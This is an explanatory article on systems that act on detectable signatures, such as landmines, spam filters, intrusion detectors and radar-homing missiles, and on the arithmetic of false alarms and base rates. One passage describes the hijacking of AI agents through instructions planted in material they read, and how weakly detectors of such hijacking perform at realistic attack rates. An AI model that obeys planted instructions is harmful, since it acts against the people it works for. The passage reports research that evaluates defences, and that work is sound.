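# Systems that act on a detectable signature instead of the target itself, and how they fail

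## What it means to act on a signature

Many automated systems act on things they cannot recognise. A spam filter blocks messages with a certain mix of words, a bank's software freezes payments that follow a certain pattern, and some missiles fly towards any source of a certain radar emission. A system's *intended target* is the thing or kind of thing people want it to act on, such as fraud or an enemy radar. The system responds instead to a *signature*, a pattern in sensor data or records that its designers take to indicate the intended target. The signature and the target occur together often enough to make these systems useful, but the match is never perfect.

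The landmine is about the simplest system that acts on a signature. It is the main example in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. International law defines an anti-personnel mine by its purpose, which is to explode when a person touches it or comes near, but no part of the mine detects whether something is a person. In a common design, a plate rests on a spring, and the mine explodes when something presses on the plate with more than about 10 kg. A soldier, a child, a cow or a car can all do that. The threshold varies by model. The demining organisation FSD gives around 5 kg for pressure mines and a pull of as little as 2 kg for tripwire mines in its explainer *What is a landmine?*.

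### From sensor to action

Moyes describes all such weapons as a chain of sensor, analysis and force. In the mine, the plate is the sensor. The spring does the analysis, since only enough weight compresses it far enough to set off the mine, and the explosion is the force. A ship's missile defence has the same three links: a radar, software that checks each echo, and a gun. Outside warfare, the last link may delete a file or stop a payment, so "action" is a better general word than "force". In every case, somebody switches the system on and, ideally, limits the area and period in which it runs, but no human examines the source of a reading before the system acts on it.

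The analysis needs a rule, which Moyes calls the *target profile*. It is the full set of conditions under which the system acts. The profile includes the signature and the *threshold*, which is the level above which a reading counts as a match. Some conditions concern the system itself. For instance, some anti-vehicle mines arm only after a delay, according to *The Humanitarian and Developmental Impact of Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2014), a joint study by the demining centre GICHD and the peace research institute SIPRI. For the basic anti-personnel mine, the signature is downward pressure, the threshold is 10 kg, and the profile is "more than 10 kg on the plate of an armed mine".

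Moyes contrasts this with an older way of using force, and credits the distinction to the researcher Heather Roff. A gunner who fires a shell applies force to a "where and when", because the gunner has judged that the enemy is in a certain place at a certain time. The enemy can be anything, since nobody has to describe it to the machine. This can still go wrong if the intelligence is stale or the shell falls short. The shell may have a sensor in its fuse, but the sensor doesn't select anything, because the shell's trajectory makes the triggering input inevitable.

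Someone who lays a mine chooses the kind of target it will strike, but whoever comes along determines where and when. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, defines autonomous weapons in a similar way. They strike when sensor readings match a generalised profile, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what they will hit, or exactly where and when. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and under it the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

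Some guided missiles are an intermediate case, in which an operator selects a particular radar signal and the missile follows it. The place and time of impact are not fixed in advance, but a human has chosen the object, or at least its appearance to the sensor.

### What a sensor can express

Moyes says that a profile has to use the "language" of the system's sensors, meaning the quantities they can measure. A mine with a pressure plate responds only to weight, and no weight identifies someone as an enemy or an adult. Some anti-armour munitions use the heat and shape of a vehicle, some torpedoes use sound, and missile defences combine a radar echo with speed and direction. A profile can fit its intended targets quite closely. Moyes suggests that a system tuned to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships might match few other objects, if any.

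How well a signature identifies a target depends largely on whether the property that makes it a target can be detected physically. The ICRC contrasts an enemy submarine with ordinary utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A given type of submarine has a sonar signature, a shape and a way of moving that a merchant ship is unlikely to reproduce. But civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving trucks similar in shape to the soldiers' trucks, and the difference is who is using the truck, and for what, at that moment. In the same paper, the ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and one about to shoulder a weapon may make much the same movements. A better sensor would measure those movements more accurately but would not show which soldier was surrendering.

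In the podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) describe two translations. Designers first turn a human idea into a pattern of data, well before the system encounters anything. The machine later compares live readings with that pattern. Errors can enter at either step, and an accurate comparison can't correct a poor pattern. When a mine explodes under a child, for example, it has usually worked as built.

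Sometimes even the designers cannot state the pattern. Moyes notes that when software learns a profile from examples, people may be unable to find out which features trigger a match, and false matches may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice.

### Two sets and four failures

Moyes draws the relationship as two overlapping circles, with the intended targets in *T* and everything that fits the profile in *P*. In the overlap (*T* ∩ *P*), the system does what people wanted. It misses intended targets outside the profile (*T* \ *P*) and acts on things inside the profile that nobody meant to hit (*P* \ *T*). The system does not distinguish between intended and unintended targets within *P*, because everything there produces a qualifying reading. That distinction exists only in the intentions of the people who built or deployed the system, and Moyes calls the profile "always only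 an approximation of intent".

A large share of landmine victims are unintended. Civilians made up about 84% of the 6,929 casualties that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded for 2025, and half of them were children, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The count includes casualties from unexploded ordnance, so it is not an error rate for mines. It is consistent with the point in ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an earlier edition of the campaign's annual survey, that a mine's user cannot aim it at a specific person.

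A signature-based system can fail by missing an intended target or by acting on something that isn't one. Either failure can be accidental or deliberately caused.

| | Nobody arranged it | Somebody arranged it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system leaves out an intended target** | Miss | Evasion |
| **The system lets in something else** | Collateral match | Spoofing |

The anti-theft gate at a shop door can fail in all four ways. Its intended target is stolen goods, and its signature is the response of a live security tag.

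- *Miss*: a thief walks out with a jacket whose tag happened to fall off that morning.
- *Evasion*: a thief carries the jacket out in a foil-lined bag that blocks the tag's signal.
- *Collateral match*: the alarm sounds for a customer who has paid, because the cashier forgot to take the tag off.
- *Spoofing*: an accomplice who has stolen nothing walks through with a live tag in one pocket, to draw the guard away. The tag is a *decoy*, an object that someone uses to make the wrong thing fit the profile.

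The second question matters because accidental failures are easier to predict than deliberate ones. A shop that counts its forgotten tags can expect a similar number next month, but it can't predict foil-lined bags the same way, because thieves change their methods once they learn how the gate works. The ICRC similarly concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict, because spoofing, hacking and other countermeasures are more common there than in peacetime.

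Mines have failed in both ways. GICHD and SIPRI report that soldiers normally bury anti-vehicle mines no deeper than 5 cm, because below that the soil may shield the fuse from the vehicle overhead, causing a miss. Armies also spoof mines to clear minefields, setting off explosives above them so that the blast presses the plates as a vehicle would. Manufacturers responded with shock-resistant fuses.

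A deminer's metal detector is also a signature-based system, and it shows how a target can evade one. Its intended target is the mine, and the signature it detects is metal. Some manufacturers use plastic casings and so little metal that most detectors struggle to find the mine. Demining teams can switch to dogs and other animals that smell the explosive's vapour, a signature much closer to what makes the mine dangerous, although thick vegetation and bad weather limit their use.

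### What a narrower profile buys

A stricter profile can reduce collateral matches, as the anti-vehicle mine shows. Moyes gives its threshold as about 150 kg, compared with 10 kg for the anti-personnel mine. Far fewer things press that hard, so most people on foot, including soldiers, fall outside the profile. That does not matter to an army trying to stop tanks, but it would make the mine ineffective against infantry. GICHD and SIPRI note that some smaller vehicles may also pass over it safely. According to Moyes, a narrow profile generally risks excluding real targets whose readings do not match it closely enough, while a crude one includes more things that are not targets.

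The protection is also weaker than the figure suggests. Fuses respond to momentary force, and a moving body exerts more force than its weight. Research that the charity Landmine Action carried out with Loughborough University and presented in May 2001, as described by Human Rights Watch, found that a person running, skipping or getting down from a truck could far exceed the equivalent of 150 kg. According to press coverage that Moyes quotes, a skipping child could do so quite easily. The threshold also varies, and in the podcast Moyes puts it at "maybe 30, 50 kilograms or more". It can also change after manufacture. Human Rights Watch mentions reports of deminers finding anti-vehicle mines without their pressure plates, which sharply lowers the force needed to set them off and in effect turns them into very large anti-personnel mines.

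A strict threshold can't make up for measuring the wrong property. Weight separates vehicles from walkers fairly well, but it doesn't show whose vehicle it is. GICHD and SIPRI found that tractors, private cars, aid vehicles and even large animals set off anti-vehicle mines, and that no pressure or magnetic fuse can reliably distinguish a military target from a civilian one.

Some fuses combine magnetic, seismic and other sensors, which GICHD and SIPRI accept makes them more selective. Russia told arms-control talks in 2003 that modern fuses could classify an object with a probability above 0.95, but that figure means little unless we know the categories. A fuse could recognise every truck as a truck and still not identify which ones belong to the army. These fuses are also expensive, and most of the anti-vehicle mines now harming countries after a war are older and simpler.

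The surroundings can also change so that more things fit an unchanged profile. In north-western Cambodia, people had walked and farmed by hand for years on land that held anti-vehicle mines, because they were too light to set them off. Then farmers grew richer and bought tractors, which were heavy enough. In February 2012, a truck in Banteay Meanchey province hit two of the mines, and eight farmers died. The study reports that casualties from anti-vehicle mines in Cambodia had doubled in recent years even as those from anti-personnel mines fell.

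### Why people use signatures anyway

People accept these failures because a signature lets them act when they cannot judge the target directly. Often they do not know where the target is, or whether it will come at all. A mine covers a path that no sentry is watching for as long as its fuse works. Signatures also allow a faster response, since a ship's crew may have no time to study an incoming missile before a gun has to fire at it. Moyes adds that a weapon with a sensor can sometimes strike more precisely, or with less force, than one that has to hit a whole area.

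Before the second battle of El Alamein in 1942, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel had to hold off a much larger British army in the Egyptian desert, and ordered his engineers to lay 451,372 mines. GICHD and SIPRI record that about 180,000 of these were British anti-vehicle mines from abandoned British minefields. The Germans could reuse them without changing what triggered them, because a British tank presses on the ground much as a German one does.

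Civilian systems use signatures for the same reasons. Mail providers can already describe what spam tends to look like, and software can check a billion messages against that description. No provider could employ enough people to read every message before delivery, or list in advance the addresses that next month's spammers will use.

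## Error rates, base rates and where to set the threshold

A spring determines whether a mine fires, but most other systems compare a number with a threshold. A mail filter gives each message a score, a radar measures the strength of each echo, and the system acts on anything above its threshold. If intended targets always scored higher than everything else, the designer could set the threshold between the two groups. Their scores usually overlap, so any threshold produces some errors.

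Engineers describe those errors with two rates. The *true-positive rate*, or detection rate, is the share of intended targets that the system matches. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-targets that it matches. As long as nobody is trying to fool the system, its false positives are collateral matches and the targets it fails to match are misses. Each rate is calculated within a single group, either targets or non-targets, so neither depends on how common targets are.

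### Trading one error for the other

The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) has a simple example of a signal in noise. With no target present, the sensor's readings scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A target adds a fixed amount to the reading. If it adds 2, the two rates change with the threshold as follows:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
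|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% |

A receiver operating characteristic, or *ROC curve*, plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The name reflects the theory's origins in work on radar receivers. The curve runs from the point where the system matches nothing to the point where it matches everything. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve, so a designer who wants a better curve needs a better measurement. If the target adds 4 to the reading instead of 2, a threshold of 3 catches 84% of targets and still matches only 0.13% of non-targets. If the target adds almost nothing, the curve approaches the diagonal, where the system matches targets and non-targets at the same rate and does no better than a coin toss.

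Researchers often reduce a detector's ROC curve to the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. Detectors with the same area can still perform differently at a given false positive rate. One textbook shows two curves with equal areas, but if the designer can accept a false positive rate of at most 10%, one detector catches 80% of targets and the other only 50%.

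### The likelihood ratio

Real sensors usually measure several things at once, such as an object's speed, direction and echo strength, and the system has to combine them into one score. The best score is the *likelihood ratio*:

> L(x) = P(x | target) / P(x | not target)

Here x is everything the sensor measured, and P(x | target) is the probability (or, for a continuous measurement, the probability density) of getting those measurements from a target. A ratio of 50 means the reading is 50 times as common among targets as among other things. In the noise example, where a target adds 2, a reading of 1 has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way, while a reading of 3 has a ratio of about 55.

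The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other score can do better than the likelihood ratio. Once a designer sets the highest acceptable false-positive rate, the rule that catches the largest share of targets within that limit is to act whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds some cutoff. Acting on a given kind of reading adds to both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and the likelihood ratio is the first increase divided by the second. The best rule therefore includes the readings with the highest ratios first and works down until it reaches the false-positive limit. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) points out that the problem reduces to a cutoff on this one variable, however complicated the measurements are.

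Designers seldom know the two probabilities. The textbook illustrates the difficulty with the task of writing down the probability of every possible picture of a cat. Designers can instead build a score from examples and hope that it ranks inputs in roughly the same order as the ratio of the two probabilities would. Only the order matters, because any score that ranks inputs the same way can give the same decisions.

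### Where to put the cutoff

The Neyman-Pearson lemma leaves the cutoff open. It depends on the base rate, *p*, and on what each kind of error costs. Call the cost of a false match *F* and the cost of a miss *M*, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Once the reading is in, let *q* be the probability that its source is a target. Acting then has an expected cost of F × (1 − q), because the action is a mistake only if the source is not a target. Holding back has an expected cost of M × q. The system should act when holding back would cost more:

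> M × q > F × (1 − q), which is the same as q / (1 − q) > F / M

The left-hand side of the second form is the odds that the source is a target. By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the odds before the reading multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

> q / (1 − q) = L(x) × p / (1 − p)

Substituting this into the inequality gives the rule:

> act when L(x) > F × (1 − p) / (M × p)

The textbook's version also includes rewards, and its example shows how far payoffs can shift the cutoff. Only one input in a million is a target, a false alarm costs 100, and finding a target earns 1,000,000. The cutoff is then about 100. At that cutoff, the chance that the input is a target is only about one in 10,000, but acting is still worthwhile.

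A missile defence is similar, because its designers mainly want to avoid misses. Suppose one radar track in 100 is an incoming missile, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted burst of gunfire. The cutoff is then about 0.1, so the ship should fire even at a reading that is nearly ten times as common among harmless objects as among missiles. But that assumes a false match wastes only ammunition. If the harmless object might be an airliner, and its loss would be as bad as the ship's, the cutoff rises to 99.

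In a mail filter, false matches do more harm than misses. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and losing a genuine message is as bad as letting 100 spam messages through. The filter should then block a message only if its signature is at least 100 times as common in spam as in genuine mail, which makes the message about 99% likely to be spam. If spam fell to a tenth of all mail, that cutoff would have to rise from 100 to 900, even though the relative harm of the two errors hadn't changed. Mailboxes with different shares of spam can therefore need different thresholds.

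### How many matches are right

Someone who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That is the *precision*, the share of matches that are intended targets. Targets that the system matches make up p × TPR of all inputs, where TPR is the true-positive rate, and false matches make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false-positive rate. So:

> precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

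Take a detector with a 99% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and give it 100,000 inputs:

| Base rate | Targets matched | Non-targets matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The detector and its ROC curve are the same in every row. A match always multiplies the odds of a target by 99, but when targets are rare, the odds start so low that most matches are still wrong. Overlooking this is the *base-rate fallacy*, which *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists among ten common mistakes in security research. Of the 49 researchers who answered its survey, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in their field.

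When targets become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attempts at deception and wrongly interrupts 1% of innocent interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack and 8.3% if one in 1,000 is. Cutting wrongful interruptions to 0.1% brings precision back to 47.4% at the lower base rate.

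Low precision can be acceptable if acting on a false alarm does little harm. Most people would put up with some needless callbacks before large bank transfers, but not with a system that kept blocking their routine calls. Checking only the large transfers may also improve precision, if attacks are more common among them.

### A weapon that looks for hot engines

In the Article 36 paper, Moyes describes a weapon that detects the heat of any vehicle engine, and a commander who wants to use it against enemy armour. Suppose there are 20 armoured and 80 civilian vehicles in the area, and all of them fit the profile. If the weapon strikes one at random, it has a one-in-five chance of hitting an armoured one.

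A better heat sensor would not improve the weapon's precision, because the weapon already matches every armoured vehicle and every civilian one. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are both 100%, so its precision equals the base rate. A hot engine has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it is as common among civilian vehicles in this area as among military ones. In a desert with no civilian traffic, every vehicle the same weapon hit would be military. Moyes quotes a legal commentary that makes a similar comparison for real munitions that detect the heat and shape of armoured vehicles. According to the commentary, an attack with them is more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a populated area where military and civilian vehicles mix.

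Moyes also objects to testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that it targets armoured vehicles. Such a test would measure the true-positive rate but not the false-positive rate. Even with both rates, the commander would need to know how many civilian vehicles were in the area.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the best-known application of this arithmetic to computer security. An intrusion detection system searches a network's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and computers that write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about 10 records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000 records.

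If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, then 66% of its alarms are real. A more realistic detection rate of 70% lowers that only to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten, which gives about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. One security officer could in theory investigate them all, but Axelsson thought that with so many false alarms, nobody would care when the alarm went off.

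He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits these systems more than the ability to recognise intrusions. In the published tests he reviewed, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed, although a few came close to the rate it required.

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an estimate and that the result depends on what counts as one event. He also acknowledged assuming that staff would tolerate false alarms only up to about half of all alarms. He based that figure on studies of power stations, paper mills and other plants, because nobody had run the experiment on security staff.

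### What later measurements found

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% were related to a successful attack. That is far below Axelsson's 2%, though the two figures are not quite comparable because Axelsson counted attempted intrusions as real ones. At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and since 2020 software has blocked many of the sources automatically.

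Another 49% were what the security industry calls *benign triggers*, where the rule correctly matched the activity it described but the activity had an innocent explanation. For example, 2.7 million alerts came from outside firms that the centre had brought in to test its defences. Fixing bugs in the rules would not remove these alerts. Despite all these alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks in the period raised no relevant network alert that the researchers could find or that the incident reports mentioned. These figures come from one unusually open research network, and Yang and colleagues warn that other sites may differ.

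*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how people cope with false alarms. Volunteers, recruited largely through a US university, played junior analysts and judged 50 alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Both groups caught most of the real attacks, with no significant difference between them. But the group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and its decisions had a median precision of 33%, compared with 80% for the other group.

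The base rate again explains much of that drop in precision. The group with fewer false alarms passed on roughly a fifth of them as real. People who judged alarms equally well but saw seven real ones and 43 false ones would have a precision of about 40%. So the experiment does not show that people become much worse at judging each alarm, and it does not support Axelsson's fear that they stop paying attention. It was also a mild test of that fear, because the task took less than an hour and only 86% of the alarms were false, compared with 98% in his scenario. An earlier experiment on phishing emails did find that people missed more attacks when attacks were very rare.

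The same problem affects tools that monitor AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using email, payment services and other software. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors for such hijackings and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. Real hijackings are probably much rarer. One detector they trained had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, which looks respectable. But when attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one, and when they made up 0.1%, its precision was 0.4%.

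A detector's false-positive rate depends on which innocent cases it is tested on. One detector flagged 12% of ordinary innocent sessions but 39% of the innocent sessions that the benchmark's designers had made hard to tell from attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision, the share of flagged sessions that were attacks, ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the mix of innocent sessions. A vendor's false-positive rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who does not know which innocent cases were in the test.

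### Where the theory stops

Detection theory can show how best to use a measurement, but it cannot add information that the measurement lacks. The supercomputing centre's own security scans look much like an attacker's, so no threshold on the scanning pattern will separate them. Analysts had to use a list of authorised scanners' addresses, and the list was incomplete. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it. A second detector helps only if it picks up a difference that the first cannot.

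A poorly chosen signature also wastes staff time. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network intrusion rules, found that rules relying on a proxy for the attack caused significantly more unnecessary work for analysts. Rules that matched a general characteristic of malicious behaviour did too, though security staff believe such rules catch more attacks.

The theory also treats the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio as fixed. That is reasonable for noise in a radar receiver, but thieves, spammers and hackers can change how they appear to the sensor. Once shoplifters carry foil-lined bags, the shop gate's old detection rate no longer applies. Axelsson expected the same with commercial intrusion detectors, because vendors cannot keep their signatures secret and skilled attackers will vary their methods to avoid detection. *Dos and Don'ts* recommends testing against an attacker who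 studies the system for weaknesses. More than half of the 30 papers it reviewed, all from leading security conferences, did not fully address such attacks.

An attacker can take advantage of low precision without changing appearance. Axelsson mentions old advice for burglars to break in during normal working hours, when guards are more likely to assume that an alarm is another false one.

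## Weapons that home on radar emissions

An anti-radiation missile flies towards the source of a radar signal. To evade the missile, the radar's crew can stop the signal at any moment by switching the radar off, but it detects nothing while it is off.

### How the missile finds a radar

The target is usually part of a surface-to-air missile battery, a group of vehicles carrying missiles, crew and one or more radars. Long-range search radars, also called early-warning radars, detect approaching aircraft. A fire-control radar then tracks one aircraft closely enough to guide a missile to it. Both kinds send out pulses and measure the echoes. The strength of the pulse falls with the square of distance. The echo weakens again on its way back, so its strength at the radar falls with the fourth power. At twice the distance, the pulse is a quarter as strong and the echo a sixteenth as strong. An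 aircraft can therefore usually detect a radar before the radar detects the aircraft.

The main American missile of this kind is the AGM-88 HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile). Its seeker is passive, meaning it sends out no signal of its own. Air Combat Command's *AGM-88 HARM* (2022) describes a fixed antenna in the nose that receives a broad band of radio frequencies, and a guidance system that steers towards the emission.

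Such a receiver picks up many radars at once, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. Radar types differ in frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses, which together form a signature. The receiver's software compares this signature with a library of radars that analysts have recorded. *Dealing With Air Defenses* (Tirpak, 1999) describes how this worked on the F-16CJ, the fighter that the US Air Force used against air defences. A pod under the aircraft measured incoming signals, identified the type of radar and ranked the threats for the pilot. It searched only for the types that the Air Force had specified. On the older F-4G, a second crew member had done this work, partly by recognising the sound of each radar's signal.

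The library of radar signals must be kept current, because the missile will miss a radar whose signal is absent or has changed since the last update. Technicians tuned the first HARM seekers to particular threats in advance, so every base or ship had to store several versions, according to Parsch (2002), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. A version introduced in 1986 had memory that the services could reprogram at short notice. In *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD [suppression of enemy air defences] Challenge*, Lambeth (2002) quotes an unnamed US general who complained that the Air Force now practised reprogramming its radar warning receivers only at the national level.

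Parsch describes several ways a crew can fire a HARM. If the crew knows where a battery is, it can launch from up to 150 km away, before the seeker has detected anything, and the missile searches for the signal in flight. If a radar threatens the aircraft, a warning receiver picks up the signal, and an onboard computer selects the emitter and passes the data to the missile. The seeker may also detect a radar while the missile is still under the wing, and the crew then decides whether to fire.

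### When the signal stops

A missile fired at a known radar site destroys itself if the radar shuts down before the missile has locked on, to avoid hitting friendly forces. If it has already locked on, it continues towards the radar's last known position, using instruments that track its own movements, but Parsch notes that it is then less accurate. A passive seeker measures the direction of a signal, and an error of one degree puts the estimated position off by about 175 metres at a range of 10 km.

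The HARM's warhead weighs about 66 kg, which is too small to make up for a large error. Tirpak explains that the designers accepted a small warhead in exchange for speed. A HARM can destroy a radar vehicle but not the launchers and other vehicles parked around it.

The designers wanted speed because it leaves a radar crew less time to switch off. During NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, Serb crews often switched off in time anyway. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001), a book for the research institute RAND, quotes a US commander as saying that they would emit for 20 seconds and then shut down. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers roughly 13 km in that time, so one fired from further away would still be in the air when the signal ended.

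A missile that loses its signal can hit something else. On 28 April 1999, a HARM hit an empty house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of Bulgaria, which was not at war. NATO said that one of its aircraft had fired in self-defence at a radar near the border, about 30 miles away. According to the BBC, NATO's spokesman Jamie Shea said that the missile strayed after the radar went off. In the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*, analysts speculated that Yugoslav forces had deliberately provoked the shot and then switched the radar off. Neither account explains why the missile did not continue towards the radar's last position, as Parsch and Tirpak say it should. By early June, NATO had admitted that five missiles from its aircraft had landed in Bulgaria by mistake, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard's *HL Deb 07 June 1999 vol 601 c141WA* (1999), which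 does not specify how many were HARMs.

Later missiles rely less on the signal. The AGM-88E, in full production since 2012, adds satellite navigation, which helps it stay on course for the emitter's last known position. It also has its own small radar and software that recognises targets, so it can strike a battery's control vehicle as well as the emitter.

### A missile fired by a crew and a drone that waits

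Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), also attacks radars but can search for them for much longer. It is a *loitering munition*, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. IAI's brochure, *HARPY*, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and attacks radars. It can search for up to nine hours, according to the think tank CEPA. A HARM flying its full 150 km at twice the speed of sound would take about four minutes.

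In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) distinguish weapons by who picks the specific target. Someone who fires a homing missile has already chosen its target. Even if the seeker locks on only after launch, the crew aims the missile so that only that target should be in the seeker's view. Someone who launches a Harpy chooses a class of target and a broad area, but does not know which radar the weapon will strike. Scharre repeats the distinction in *Army of None*, and Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* applies it to these two weapons.

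A HARM crew does not always choose a particular emission. More than half of the HARMs that NATO fired in 1999 were pre-emptive shots, according to Lambeth. For these, the crew chose a place where it expected a radar, and the missile would home on a signal only if one appeared. When a HARM is fired in self-defence, a computer may select the emitter. HARM still differs from Harpy in its short flight, which leaves little time for a different radar to come on.

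Harpy is more like a mine, because whoever switches on a matching radar determines when and where it strikes. A radar crew will outlast a HARM by shutting down for ten minutes, but may have to stay off the air for hours to outlast a Harpy. Harpy's long search also gives other radars more time to enter the area or start emitting. The United States worked on a similar weapon, Tacit Rainbow, but never deployed it. Tirpak reports that it was too expensive and had technical problems.

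IAI also claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for Harpy, but its brochure gives no figures. Bode and Watts (2023) warn in *Loitering munitions* that much of the public information about such weapons comes from sources close to their makers. They add that most manufacturers say a human operator has to approve each strike, so we may learn little from the loitering munitions used in recent wars, including in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, about a weapon that selects its own radar targets.

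### Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999

When a US-led coalition began its air campaign against Iraq in January 1991, it used surprise and deception to make as many Iraqi missile crews as possible switch on their radars. According to Lambeth's 2002 article, coalition sensors recorded nearly 100 radar emissions in the first four hours, and aircraft fired more than 500 HARMs in the first 24 hours. By the sixth day, emissions from Iraq's missile, gun and early-warning radars had fallen by 95%. The coalition then used bombs and other missiles to destroy the defences themselves.

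The 95% figure measures the drop in radar emissions, not the number of radars the coalition had destroyed. A receiver detects nothing from either a wrecked radar or a working one whose crew is afraid to use it. Lambeth attributes much of the drop to fear, since Iraqi crews had learned that switching on their radars invited an attack.

In 1999, Serb crews dispersed their missile batteries from nearly all the known bases before the first strikes. They kept most of their radars off, and when they did turn one on, they used it briefly and then moved. Radars in the north tracked NATO aircraft and sent the data over buried cables to gunners and missile crews in the south, who needed no active radar nearby. Some missile crews tracked aircraft optically instead.

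Over 78 days, NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs. Lambeth's book counts 389 fired at radars of the SA-6, a mobile Soviet-designed system, and 208 at those of the older SA-3. NATO had estimated that there were 25 SA-6 and 16 SA-3 fire-control radars, so it fired an average of more than 14 missiles per radar. Yet in the final week, its spokesmen could confirm the destruction of only three of about 25 SA-6 batteries. More batteries may have been damaged, because a HARM destroys only the radar and pilots often could not check the result.

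Major General Bruce Carlson, who was in charge of the US Air Force's operational requirements, told Tirpak that the Iraqis tended to leave their radars on, both in 1991 and later, while the Serbs were much more sophisticated. Lambeth disagrees about the later period. He says that Iraqi crews learned from the HARM's success in 1991 and developed the survival tactics that the Serbs used while American and allied aircraft patrolled the no-fly zones over Iraq in the 1990s. He says NATO's planners should have expected these tactics.

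### Whether a silent radar is a defeated one

If NATO aimed to destroy the Serb defences, it failed against most of the radars. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, said his side came to realise that the Serb crews meant to survive rather than die trying to shoot down an aircraft. McLaughlin, in *Hostile Airspace*, points out that the crews fired as many missiles on the last day as on the first, but Lambeth reports that they fired only a few on the first night, which weakens the comparison.

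NATO did much better at protecting its aircraft. Serb forces reportedly launched more than 800 surface-to-air missiles but shot down only two aircraft, in a campaign of about 35,000 flights. They fired most of them from fixed sites without radar guidance, which made a hit much less likely. The HARM doesn't fully explain the low losses. Perhaps a third of the missiles were guided, and Lambeth also mentions jamming, decoys and pilots' evasive manoeuvres.

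One of the two losses suggests that HARMs could protect aircraft without being fired. On the fourth night, an SA-3 battery shot down an F-117, a stealth aircraft. According to press reports that Lambeth cites, F-16s carrying HARMs might have deterred the battery from emitting, but they had left before the F-117 came under fire. The reports also attribute the loss to poor jamming and to flying much the same route four nights in a row.

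A radar that is off cannot guide a missile, so silence achieves the purpose of suppression. Carlson was less impressed by it, saying, "If they're not emitting, then you're not suppressing very much". A radar stays off only as long as its crew expects an attack, so NATO had to keep sending aircraft to threaten radars that it had not destroyed. That left fewer flights for other targets, although NATO's governments had approved so few targets that this made little difference. Mission planners also had to keep surveillance aircraft further away than they would have liked.

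For most of the war, NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet, which made it harder for pilots to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Lambeth attributes that floor mainly to guns and shoulder-fired missiles rather than to the radars that survived. Flying at 15,000 feet gave no protection against the SA-3 and SA-6, which could reach 50,000 feet. A HARM cannot find shoulder-fired missiles because they home on heat instead of using radar.

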